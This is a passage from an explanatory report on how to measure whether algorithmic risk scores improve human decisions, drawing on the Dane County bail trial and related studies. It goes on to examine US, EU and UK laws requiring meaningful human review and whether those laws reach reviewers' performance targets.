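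## The Dane County bail trial and how to measure whether a score helps

OEFA could count the cases its analysts closed on time, but not the cases they decided correctly. A court that gives its judges a risk score has the same problem. It can count how often judges agree with the score and try to check how well the score predicts, but neither figure shows whether decisions improved.

In the Colorado hotline trial, an agreement rate would not have shown the improvement. The score's accuracy can also be a misleading measure of whether it helps. An accurate score may only repeat what the judge already knew from the file, and a mediocre one may still help by pointing to an old conviction the judge had overlooked.

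A score's accuracy is also hard to measure, because the court sees only the outcome of the decision the judge made. If the judge releases a defendant, the court learns whether that person returns for trial and stays out of trouble. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns what would have happened on release. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it while advising a company that made small loans. The company had repayment records only for applicants its loan officers had approved. It could check an algorithm that would have refused some of those people, but not one that would have approved people the officers refused. Guessing from similar borrowers is risky, because an officer may have refused someone for a reason that isn't in the data.

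### A score for half the hearings

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of a bail score from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a first hearing, a court commissioner (called a judge in the academic papers on the trial) chooses between a signature bond, which requires no payment, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before release. This choice does not fully determine who is released, since some defendants pay their bail, and some with a signature bond stay in jail because another authority, such as immigration, wants them held.

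The score is the Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of American jurisdictions use. From nine facts about the defendant's age, charge and criminal record, it rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new offence from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. A local formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. In a random half of hearings, the commissioner, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer all received the score (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*). The researchers also knew what the recommendation would have been in the other half.

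Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial, using interim data that covered about 40% of enrolled cases. An earlier version of the paper (2024) gives the number of cases for each combination of decision and recommendation.

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
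| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Commissioner chose a signature bond, score recommended cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Commissioner chose cash bail, score recommended a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement rate | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Commissioners' decisions agreed with the score 5.6 percentage points more often when they could see it. Yet they imposed cash bail about as often, in 25.2% of cases without the score and 25.6% with it. The score seems to have changed who got cash bail more than how many people got it.

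### Comparing errors that nobody can count

A commissioner can make two kinds of error. One is a missed risk, where someone gets a signature bond and is then arrested again. The other is unnecessary bail, where someone gets cash bail but would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. The court can count missed risks, although new arrests are not the same as new crimes. It can't count unnecessary bail because of the selective labels problem, which is that the data don't show what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

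Randomisation still makes it possible to compare the hidden errors. Suppose commissioners hear 1,000 cases without the score and grant 750 signature bonds, and 180 of those people reoffend while 570 do not. In another 1,000 cases with the score, they again grant 750, and 165 people reoffend while 585 do not. Missed risks have fallen by 15. Because cases were assigned by chance, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If that number is X, unnecessary bail went to X − 570 people without the score and X − 585 with it, which is a fall of 15 whatever X is. Adding the two reductions, the score prevented 30 errors per 1,000 cases.

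In the paper's notation, p₀₁ is the share of all cases in which a person who would not reoffend gets cash bail, and p₀₀ is the share in which such a person gets a signature bond. The two must add up to the same total in both groups, so

p₀₁(with) − p₀₁(without) = p₀₀(without) − p₀₀(with)

and the court can observe everything on the right-hand side. If p₁₀ is the share of missed risks, and w is the harm of one unnecessary bail decision relative to one missed risk, the score's total effect on errors is the change in p₁₀ plus w times the change in p₀₁.

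This works only if the score affects defendants' behaviour solely through the commissioner's decision. That is probably close to true in Dane County, but the defence lawyers also saw the score. A lawyer who learned that a client had a high risk of missing court might have phoned the client the night before the court date, and the comparison would then wrongly count the effect of that call as an effect of the commissioner's decision.

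Commissioners who could see the score agreed with it more often, but the trial found no significant change in either kind of error. The tool would have looked modestly successful if it had been judged by its agreement rate.

The final report, which covers the whole trial, reached a similar result by a simpler comparison. Commissioners responded to the score. Among people with a rating of 5 for new offences, 45% got a signature bond with the score and 58% without it, and cash bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference. But 28% of all defendants in the group with the score reoffended, compared with 27% in the other group. Danser and colleagues also found no significant change in missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail before trial or measures of racial fairness.

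They offer two explanations but are sure of neither. The score may have predicted poorly, since defendants rated high risk for missing court missed it only a little more often than those rated low risk. Or cash bail may make little difference, since they estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not with cash bail. In that case, even perfect predictions would have helped commissioners prevent little misbehavior.

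The county began printing the score for all eligible defendants in custody on 3 January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*), four years before the final report. According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, commissioners may use the score but need not follow it.

### How the score would do alone

No hearing in the trial carried out the score's recommendation automatically, so the performance of the score alone has to be estimated from cases where the outcome is known. If a commissioner granted a signature bond against the recommendation, the court knows what happened next. If the commissioner imposed cash bail against the recommendation, nobody knows what would have happened on a signature bond. There were 89 such cases among the 943 in which the score was hidden.

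Suppose that 60 (an invented number) of the 195 people who actually got a signature bond against the score's recommendation went on to reoffend. The score would have been right about those 60 and wrong about the other 135, which is 75 more errors than the commissioners made. In the 89 unknown cases, it could have been always right or always wrong. Overall, the score alone would therefore have made between 14 fewer and 164 more errors than the commissioners.

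That range includes zero, but the relative harm of the two errors can still determine whether the commissioners or the score does better. Even if all 89 unknown cases favoured the score, it would add 135 − 89 = 46 unnecessary bail decisions while avoiding 60 missed risks. The commissioners would still do better in that case if 46w is more than 60, that is, if an unnecessary bail decision does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a missed risk.

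Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range by combining both halves of the trial and allowed for sampling error. They found that commissioners working without the score did better than the score alone on new offences of any kind if w was at least 1.78. The threshold was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent offences. The score was not clearly better at any weight they tried, from 0.01 to 100. Their summary, that replacing the judge with the score makes decisions less accurate, is a little stronger than these results support, because the evidence is clear only for violent offences if the two errors count equally.

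The score's main fault was that it recommended cash bail too often. It did so in 36% of cases, about 11 percentage points more than commissioners imposed it, and so produced much more unnecessary bail. The county could have reduced the unnecessary bail by changing the formula that turns ratings into recommendations. The comparison therefore does not show whether commissioners knew something about defendants that the score did not take into account, or were just more lenient.

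The researchers also gave the score's few inputs, but no account of the hearing, to Llama 3, an open-source language model that is now well out of date. It too was harsher than the commissioners. This result is weak evidence of what a current model could do with the whole file.

They also worked out when commissioners would benefit from seeing the score. The best rule they found was to show it only for defendants with fairly high ratings and a violence flag. That would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

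### Cases that look the same to the tool

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test to separate knowledge from leniency by comparing people's decisions on cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart.

For example, an analyst could study how emergency doctors decide whether to admit patients with internal bleeding by pairing patients who match on every input the algorithm uses. There might be 100 pairs in which the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and exactly one of the two turned out to need urgent treatment. The algorithm gives both patients in a pair the same score, so it could only choose between them at random, and would pick the right one in about 50 pairs. If the doctors admitted the right one in 62, they were probably using something outside the algorithm's data, such as how pale the patient looked, because random choice would do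 that well only about once in 100 tries. Being generally cautious or lenient would not improve the doctors' result, because they admitted exactly one patient in each pair.

The full test includes every pair. It repeatedly swaps the two decisions within randomly chosen pairs and counts how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

Alur and colleagues applied this test to real admission decisions for gastrointestinal bleeding. The doctors appeared to use information that a standard screening score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate than they were. Passing the test means that replacing people with the tool would lose some information, and that a good procedure would use both. It does not mean that people should overrule the tool whenever they disagree with it.

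The test needs outcomes that are observable whatever the decision. A patient who goes home and gets worse will usually come back, but no one can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved on release, so the test would not work for bail in Dane County without further assumptions. Hospital treatment can also improve the outcome, which makes a helpful admission look unnecessary. The pairs have to match closely too. If the admitted patients were slightly older, and the algorithm used age as an input, the doctors would get credit for information that the algorithm also had.

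### Persuasion or cover

A score may change decisions without changing what anyone believes about the case. In Alex Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, discussed earlier, judges were more likely to set lenient terms when they received a lenient recommendation than in otherwise similar cases when they did not. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If a released defendant goes on to commit a violent crime, the judge can point out that the official tool had recommended leniency.

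In the model of IPIC caseworkers, this corresponds to a fall in H, the harm the reviewer feels answerable for after a wrong acceptance. Cover can improve decisions, since a judge who fears headlines may jail people who pose little danger, and a lenient recommendation offsets that fear. A harsh recommendation should add to the fear, because departing from it has the extra downside that McLaughlin and Spiess describe.

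Dane County's commissioners got the ratings and the recommendation together, so either could have caused the rise in agreement. A third group of hearings with the ratings but no recommendation would have helped to separate their effects.

### What bail would change

Ben-Michael and colleagues count a cash bail decision as correct if the person would have reoffended on a signature bond. But if the person would have reoffended with cash bail too, the decision prevented nothing. This is a serious limitation because Danser and colleagues estimate that bail makes a useful difference for only about one defendant in 20.

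*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that estimates what will happen if somebody intervenes as well as what will happen if nobody does, whereas a risk score estimates only the latter. The triage score sorts people into four groups according to how they would behave under each decision, and the user then assigns a value to each decision for each group.

The table below uses invented losses of 100 for a new offence and 30 for a cash bail decision. The last column shows the values that a risk score implies, because the score leaves out anything that happens after bail.

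| How the person would behave | Signature bond | Cash bail (triage score) | Cash bail (risk score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out of trouble either way ("safe") | 0 | −30 | −30 |
| Reoffends only on a signature bond ("preventable") | −100 | −30 | −30 |
| Reoffends only with cash bail ("backlash") | 0 | −130 | −30 |
| Reoffends either way ("hopeless") | −100 | −130 | −30 |

Two defendants might each have a 40% chance of reoffending on a signature bond. For the first, the whole 40% is preventable and the other 60% is safe. A signature bond has an expected value of −40 and cash bail −30, so cash bail is better. For the second, the whole 40% is hopeless. The signature bond is still worth −40, but cash bail is worth −30 − 40 = −70, so the signature bond is better. Both defendants have the same risk score, so the recommendation is cash bail for both.

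A user can also add a penalty for regret, for example when a judge sets bail for someone who would have been fine without it. The values are a political and moral choice, and the method requires whoever sets them to write them down. By contrast, CVS's model gave a wrong refusal a value of zero, which became public only because of a Senate investigation.

Nobody can observe the same person under both decisions, so no record shows which group anyone belongs to. Imai and colleagues can still estimate the average value of a set of decisions under two assumptions. The values must add up in a certain way across the two possible outcomes, and the researchers must have all the information the judge used. The second assumption would be hard to defend in Dane County, where commissioners saw defendants in person. So Imai and colleagues use a separate trial of the same score in Utah, where judges decided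 from files without a hearing. The researchers obtained those files, including the arresting officers' written statements.

Utah's judges were much harsher than the score recommended. They imposed cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7% of all cases when they didn't have the score, and in 46.1% when they did. Whether this was an improvement depended on how much harm the researchers assigned to cash bail. The more they assigned, the better the decisions made with the score looked.

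The paper does not build a working triage score. Building one would be difficult because a jurisdiction would have to predict how each person responds to bail, and data on that are much weaker than data on who reoffends. The idea applies well beyond courts. For example, a hotline screener could ask whether an investigation would make a child safer, which is a different question from whether the family is high-risk.

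### Habits that form during a trial

For two and a half years, Dane County's commissioners saw the score in some hearings and not in others. By the end, commissioners deciding without the score had already used it in other hearings. They might have learned from it which facts to look for, or lost the habit of looking for them. Imai and an earlier team tested for effects of this kind and found none, but acknowledged that the test might have been too weak to detect them.

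Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with this problem. They propose measuring four effects. Suppose that after six months, reviewers with different histories get these shares of their decisions right.

| Reviewer's history | Correct decisions |
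|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 80% |
| Has it today for the first time | 86% |
| Has had it all along | 82% |
| Had it until yesterday, now works without it | 75% |

The immediate effect is 86 − 80 = 6 points. The habituation effect, the change that comes with continued use, is 82 − 86 = −4 points, perhaps because reviewers have stopped checking. Their sum, the global effect, is 2 points, which is what an organisation would gain by adopting the tool permanently. The skilling effect, the change in how well reviewers work without the tool, is 75 − 80 = −5 points.

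A trial that switches the tool on and off from case to case mixes these effects. Suppose reviewers who see the tool in half their cases develop each habit half as strongly. They would get 84% right with the tool and 77.5% without it. The trial would show a benefit of 6.5 points, more than three times the real long-term gain, partly because using the tool had made reviewers less accurate in the cases without it.

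Wang and Baiocchi recommend assigning the tool by reviewer instead, in what they call a stepped double wedge. Some reviewers always have the tool, some never do, some start using it at different times, and others stop at different times. Comparing these groups on the same day gives all four effects. However, the estimates are less precise, and the design needs more reviewers than a county with a handful of commissioners has. It also assumes that the tool stays the same throughout, but many organisations update theirs every few months.

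### When staff can answer only some alerts

People usually choose between two prediction models by comparing their AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases. For a sepsis alarm, the AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, show that a model with a higher AUC can be less useful. They used data from a sepsis warning system in eight New York hospitals to simulate staff who responded to only some alerts and could treat a limited number of patients. A model with an AUC of 0.806 reached up to 22.8% more of the patients who needed care than a model with an AUC of 0.826, even though each used its own best alert threshold.

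This can happen because AUC measures how well a model ranks all patients, while a busy team acts only on those at the top. If a team has time for 20 patients, a model that places 15 real cases in its top 20 is more useful than one that places 12 there, even if the second model ranks everyone else better. The 22.8% is the largest gap in a simulation, not a result from patients, so a hospital should not expect that much improvement from changing models. The general point is still sound, and would apply equally to a reviewer who has time to read ten difficult files a day.

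Capacity also affects how many cases a tool should flag. In an example from the paper, 10% of people ask for a service unprompted and 60% ask if the tool flags them. Flagging the top 40 of 100 people produces 0.6 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 30 requests. If the service can take 40 people, the tool should flag 60 so that every place is filled. If the service can take only 10 and chooses among requests at random, the tool should flag 30, so that people with less need don't crowd out those with more. If each person's benefit is scored from 0 to 1, the total for those served is 26 rather than the 21 from flagging 40 when there are 40 places, but only 7.1 rather than 7.0 when there are 10.

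### Which designs could detect a target

The Dane County trial varied the score and left the rest of the commissioners' work unchanged, including any targets they had. Its result therefore applies to commissioners with the same caseload and the same freedom to disagree with the score. It cannot show whether the score would have done harm in a court that expected twice as many hearings a day.

The trial gives some idea of what a strict agreement target would do. Commissioners who met a 100% target would in effect be following the score alone. About 36% of defendants would get cash bail, compared with 26% when commissioners saw the score and decided for themselves, and much of the increase would be unnecessary. With a 90% target, the rate would fall somewhere in between, depending on which overrides commissioners gave up.

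The arithmetic for hidden errors would also work if an organisation randomised a target instead of a score. It suits an agreement target better than a speed target, because it assumes that the target affects outcomes only by changing decisions. A speed target also changes how long people wait. A defendant who spends two fewer nights in jail may keep a job and stay out of trouble as a result, even if the decision itself is no better.

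Alur and colleagues' test could show more precisely how a target changes judgement. Suppose reviewers without a target pick the right case in 62% of the pairs that look identical to the tool, and reviewers with a volume target pick it in 53%. The second group has almost stopped using the evidence the tool lacks. But detecting that drop reliably would take nearly 500 informative pairs in each group, which only a large organisation could collect.

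Researchers could also use the double wedge to study a target, by having reviewers start and stop working under it at different times. That would show whether reviewers go back to reading files once the target is removed. Varying the target and the tool independently, as the Peruvian experiment did with its algorithm and deadlines, would show whether each makes the other's effects worse.

Albright's study examined a change in the recommendation rather than in the judges' targets, but it shows that a tool can alter incentives by itself. The Utah analysis can put a value on the decisions judges made, but it cannot show how they would have decided under a quota. In the sepsis simulation, researchers can lower the number of alerts that staff have time for, which is one likely effect of a volume target, but they have to assume how staff would respond.

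All of these methods except the simulation require someone to eventually record the outcomes of at least some cases. If the Home Office refuses an asylum claim and removes the claimant, it may never learn whether the person was in danger. An audit sample is the best available check in such cases.

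## Laws that require human judgement, and whether they reach the targets

Dane County's commissioners may use the bail score but do not have to follow it. Many lawmakers have gone further and required a person to make the decision, or at least to review it properly. Such a law can regulate the tool, the reviewer, or the reviewer's performance targets. Most of the main laws regulate only the tool and the reviewer, so an organisation can often comply and still discipline a reviewer for being slow.

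### Health insurers in the United States

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to decide whether care is medically necessary based on each patient's circumstances, including medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo to insurers, allows them to use software to help with these decisions, but not software that bases a decision on a large dataset instead of the patient's records.

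One of the memo's examples closely resembles nH Predict. An insurer may predict how long a patient will need post-acute care but cannot stop paying based on that prediction alone. Someone has to reassess the patient before the insurer sends a termination notice, and the patient must no longer need that level of care when payment stops.

The last condition is the most useful against a length-of-stay target, because it applies whatever the reviewer's reasons were. If a coordinator who is over the 1% limit helps end a stay too early, the insurer has broken the rule, even if a physician read the whole file. But usually somebody has to appeal before anyone finds out. In a fast appeal against a termination, the insurer has to prove its decision was right, which helps only the patients who appeal.

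CMS's answers about algorithms do not mention staff targets, so a coordinator could still time the reassessment for the forecast day to meet a target. CMS also says that insurers must publish their internal coverage criteria and cannot use AI to shift them over time. That would not stop a company from moving a threshold like EviCore's to send more requests to reviewers without changing the published criteria.

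California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that the state regulates. Their software may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients. Only a physician or another qualified professional may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and they must consider the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation. Signing medical refusals in batches without opening the records would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. Cigna's position that PxDx only checks coding would matter a good deal in California, because the requirement applies to decisions about medical necessity.

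Other states have since passed similar laws. Texas banned using automated systems to make any part of a decision to refuse care. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical refusal personally and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This covers a nurse's draft as well as a triage tool, so it applies to the kind of situation Debby Day described at Cigna. But the law sets no minimum review time, and a doctor who agrees with the nurse after two minutes may have found the case clear or may have read only the draft.

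None of these state laws would have restricted naviHealth much, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. The judge in Lokken v. UnitedHealth dismissed most of the claims for the same reason.

### European rules on scores and oversight

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid this restriction by having a person sign each decision, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

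A bank refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If producing the score did not count as a decision, the person could hold nobody to account for it, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

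This ruling could affect an agreement target indirectly, because the more managers push reviewers to follow a tool, the more likely its output is to count as the decision. But the court did not say how much reliance is too much. A high agreement rate would be poor evidence of excessive reliance, since commissioners in Dane County usually made decisions that matched the bail score even when they could not see it. Comparing decisions made with and without the score would be a better test.

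Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. It applies to high-risk systems, including many that governments use to assess asylum claims or benefits, and systems for emergency medical triage. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

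Neither of these two articles mentions workload or pay. Their closest wording to a rule on targets is probably "support", since a regulator could reasonably argue that a reviewer with four minutes per file does not have the necessary support. Awareness of automation bias would not have helped the naviHealth coordinators who already distrusted the forecasts but followed them because they feared for their jobs.

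These duties are also not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as asylum and benefits, is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cite late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement.

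The same law weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The EU wanted to reduce the burden on smaller companies, but the change applies to large agencies too.

### Britain's test of "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) contains a parallel definition for law enforcement, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the main provisions started on the same day and do not apply to earlier decisions.

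The change also made automated decisions easier to use. The old law banned most of them, while the new one generally allows them with safeguards, such as the right to contest a decision and have a person review it. An organisation whose reviewers have stopped reading files can therefore comply either by giving them more time or by accepting that the decisions are automated and adding the safeguards. The second option may well be cheaper, but it is much more restricted if the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation then needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority.

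The ICO, the data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new test in March 2026. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the authority to change it
- understand the system and its limits
- take the relevant facts into account

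This applies to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. None of the five points concerns the reviewer's time, targets or pay.

Workload can still matter because it affects whether the reviewer does these things. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports on employers that use software to score job applicants, most of whom said it only supported their managers' decisions. But managers with many applications tended to read those with high scores and pay little attention to the rest. In the ICO's case study, a manager glances at the candidates marked red and rejects them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though the manager makes the final click.

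The same reviewer can therefore be meaningfully involved in some decisions and not others on the same day. In the earlier example of a reviewer with 32 cases, the three difficult files that nobody read would presumably count as automated decisions. The organisation would have to notice this before it could add safeguards, but its log would list all 32 as human decisions.

Organisations' accounts of their own oversight are weak evidence. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output and only 2% reported no oversight. The employers in the recruitment study also thought they had human involvement.

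The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, written before the 2025 Act, came closer to dealing with targets. It says reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding a tool, and that policies and training alone cannot create this confidence. It also warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the tool and cannot show that they assessed its output. Under the guidance, reviewers should be able to explain acceptances as well as rejections. The Home Office does not ask this much of staff using IPIC, the subject of Privacy International's complaint.

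A formal agreement target would be hard to reconcile with this advice, and the monthly override meetings in Allegheny County might be too if a British agency held them. A handle-time target would not penalise overrides directly, but it would discourage them when they take longer. The ICO closed its consultation on the new draft guidance on 29 May and plans to use the guidance in a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). The ICO could include the older advice in that code and extend it to workloads.

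### Bans on rewarding refusals

One American rule does regulate reviewers' incentives. Many states pay private companies to run Medicaid, the government health programme for people on low incomes. *Coverage and authorization of services*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), governs these companies' contracts. It bars the companies from paying the people or firms that review requests in a way that gives them an incentive "to deny, limit, or discontinue medically necessary services".

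The rule does not cover Medicare Advantage or Cigna's commercial plans, but the targets in earlier sections show how far its wording would reach.

| Target | Would the ban catch it? |
|---|---|
| A bonus for each refusal | Almost certainly |
| A share of savings for a review company | Probably, though the company would say it cuts only unnecessary care |
| A limit on length of stay | Arguably, if pay depends on it |
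| A number of cases per hour | Only with evidence that speed favours refusals |
| A high agreement rate | Only if the tool tends to refuse necessary care |

The length-of-stay target fits the ban well in some ways. The ban covers people who carry out reviews, even if they can't issue refusals themselves, so it would probably include coordinators. "Limit" and "discontinue" also describe an insurer cutting a stay short. A regulator could object to the incentive to shorten some patients' stays to make up for another patient's slow recovery, without proving that any particular patient left too early.

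But the rule is about compensation. The former naviHealth coordinators said they risked discipline and dismissal, and did not say they earned a bonus for short stays. It is uncertain whether the ban would apply to them. A regulator could argue that it does, because losing a job means losing pay. The company could answer that a performance review is not compensation, and that its target removed only unnecessary days.

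The ban is even less likely to cover a speed target, because a quota of 15 cases an hour does not formally favour either outcome. Even where a nurse has already drafted a refusal, as at Cigna, a regulator would need to show that reviewers refused similar cases more often when under more pressure. Insurers have the records to check this, but the rule does not require them to.

An older federal rule in the eCFR, for certain Medicare health plans, is narrower. It bans specific payments to physicians made to induce them to limit necessary services "furnished to an individual enrollee". The rule would not cover a target for a nurse, and it might not cover a target for a whole caseload, since such a target does not reward cutting any particular patient's care.

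Insurers' own policies have similar gaps. Iowa Total Care promises in *Incentives Prohibited* not to reward reviewers for denials. Community Care goes further in *Prohibiting Financial Incentives for Utilization Management* and rules out financial incentives for decision-makers at every level. Either insurer could keep its promise and still warn a slow reviewer that their job was at risk, though neither policy is evidence that this happens.

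The Medicaid rules also set speed targets. Since January 2026, companies have had to decide ordinary requests within seven days, down from 14, and urgent ones within 72 hours. A company can meet these deadlines by hiring more reviewers or by giving each reviewer less time per file. The rules allow up to 14 more days if the company needs more information and the delay is in the patient's interest. This extension could prevent some hasty refusals of incomplete requests.

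Medicaid companies also have to publish their denial rates, the share of requests they approved after appeal, and the average and median time to a decision. These figures could reveal a sudden rise in denials, but not how long anyone spent reading the requests or how many uncontested denials were wrong.

The Senate staff who investigated UnitedHealthcare recommended that CMS tighten its rules for the committees that oversee insurers' review procedures, to keep predictive tools from unduly influencing reviewers. Tighter rules would address the 1% target better than a ban on paying for refusals would, because the target made coordinators answerable for departing from a forecast. They would not affect a speed target at an insurer with no predictive tool. A committee could check for undue influence by hiding the tool's output in a random sample of cases and seeing whether reviewers denied care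 less often in those cases.

A stronger rule would cover appraisal and discipline as well as pay. It would also require insurers to check, using an audit sample, whether reviewers with stricter targets make more wrongful refusals than those with looser ones. Insurers would object to the cost, and small ones might not have enough reviewers for a useful comparison. But the rule would not have to list every kind of target in advance.

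### When an official lets the tool decide

People can also challenge a public body's decision in court. In English judicial review, the judge asks whether an official decided lawfully, and does not usually decide the claim afresh. In 2023, Kazim and Tomlinson identified three existing principles that could apply to an official who defers to a tool, but noted that courts had not yet used them this way.

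One rule is that officials must not fetter their discretion. If Parliament has given someone a choice, that person must make it. In a 1970 case that Kazim and Tomlinson cite, a housing minister had refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because of a policy of refusing whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court overturned the decision because the agriculture minister had in effect made it. An official who follows every recommendation without thought has arguably handed over the decision in the same way.

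Officials must also consider what the law makes relevant and disregard what is irrelevant. An official who looks only at a risk score may ignore evidence the law requires them to consider. Using a score for a decision it was not designed to support could also be an error.

Lastly, officials have a duty to make reasonable inquiries into the facts. Suppose an asylum caseworker relies on a summary that says the claimant contradicted himself, and never reads his explanation 30 pages into the transcript. Courts give officials a good deal of freedom over how much to investigate, but the claimant could argue that reading the explanation was a reasonable step because the transcript was already in the file.

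A target could also make a decision unlawful. A weekly quota has no bearing on whether a claimant faces persecution, so a caseworker who refused a claim to reach the quota would be relying on an irrelevant consideration. But caseworkers are unlikely to record that reason, and the claimant may not even know that the department used a tool.

Wisconsin's Supreme Court faced a similar problem of proof when Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence. The trial judge had cited scores from COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. According to *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), the court said a score could inform a sentence but would raise constitutional problems if it were "the determinative factor". It upheld the sentence because the judge had explained that other factors supported it. A judge or official can sincerely give such an explanation and still have been swayed by the score.

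Courts can act more easily when a published rule sets the time limit. In 2015 England's Court of Appeal struck down a fast-track timetable for appeals by detained asylum claimants because it was too short for the system to be fair. An internal quota for caseworkers would be harder to challenge on that ground, because a court would have to find that the quota made the whole system unfair, and staff might be able to meet it without rushing difficult cases. If one claimant won, the court would usually send the claim back for a new decision, perhaps by a caseworker with the same quota.

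### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms, 20 of which restrict solely automated decisions. Green argues that most of these laws expect people to oversee algorithms in ways that research mostly shows they cannot do reliably. Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes faulty tools look safe, which lets agencies and vendors justify using them and leave the staff who sign the decisions to take the blame.

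Even a careful reviewer would find some faults very hard to notice. *Supervising Automated Decisions* gives the example of MELD, a score that helps decide who gets a liver transplant first. One study found that women on the waiting list had a 19% higher risk of dying than men with the same score. A doctor who sees one patient at a time could easily miss this difference, because it shows up only in comparisons of many patients. The chapter concludes that supervision cannot make up for a tool unfit for its purpose.

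Extra information does not always help people either. In a 1943 experiment that the chapter describes, a formula with two variables predicted the grades of 162 new college students slightly better than counsellors did, even though the counsellors also had interviews and several more test results.

Green would let agencies use algorithms and keep the people who check them, but an agency would have to justify a tool in writing before using it in important decisions. It would need evidence that the tool improves staff decisions and that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan.

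The main reply is that people sometimes oversee tools well. Allegheny County's hotline workers noticed many families whose scores were too low, and Kazim and Tomlinson conclude from the Dutch experiments and other research that automation bias cannot be assumed. This is good evidence against the view that oversight never works. But the Allegheny workers had their own evidence about each family, which many reviewers lack, so their success makes Green's demand for evidence from each workplace more reasonable.

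A more practical objection is that evidence that a tool helps may not exist until staff have used it. For Colorado's hotline tool, that evidence came from a trial in which workers used it on real reports. A strict ban on using unproven tools would have prevented the trial. Green's approach could still work if an agency first sought approval for a limited trial, then for wider use if the results were good.

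Public approval also does little to protect unpopular groups. Voters may be content with a tool that wrongly refuses asylum claimants, and few of them will read a technical evaluation. Courts and individual appeals would still be necessary. People also benefit from explaining themselves to the person deciding their case, even if that person is no more accurate than software, provided the reviewer has time to listen.

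Green's proposal could address performance targets more directly than most of the laws above, but only if the agency tests its tool under the targets it intends to use. Results from reviewers with plenty of time are a poor guide to how the same reviewers will decide in a hurry. naviHealth tightened its target within a year, so even a good study of its coordinators in 2022 might not have applied in 2023. An approval should therefore specify the workload and the targets, and lapse if managers make them stricter. For example, an agency that approved a tool for reviewers closing 25 cases a day would need new evidence before asking them to close 32.

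## Working procedures meant to make reviewers weigh the evidence

Green would require an agency to show that its planned oversight works before relying on it. The agency can change what reviewers see on the screen, how much work they get, or how someone checks their decisions afterwards. Most of the experiments test changes to the screen, which are the cheapest of the three.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

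In one procedure, the reviewer must record their own view before seeing the tool's recommendation. Techniques like this, which interrupt quick acceptance and push a person to think about the case, are called cognitive forcing. The procedure addresses automation bias because the reviewer first looks at the evidence without a suggested answer.

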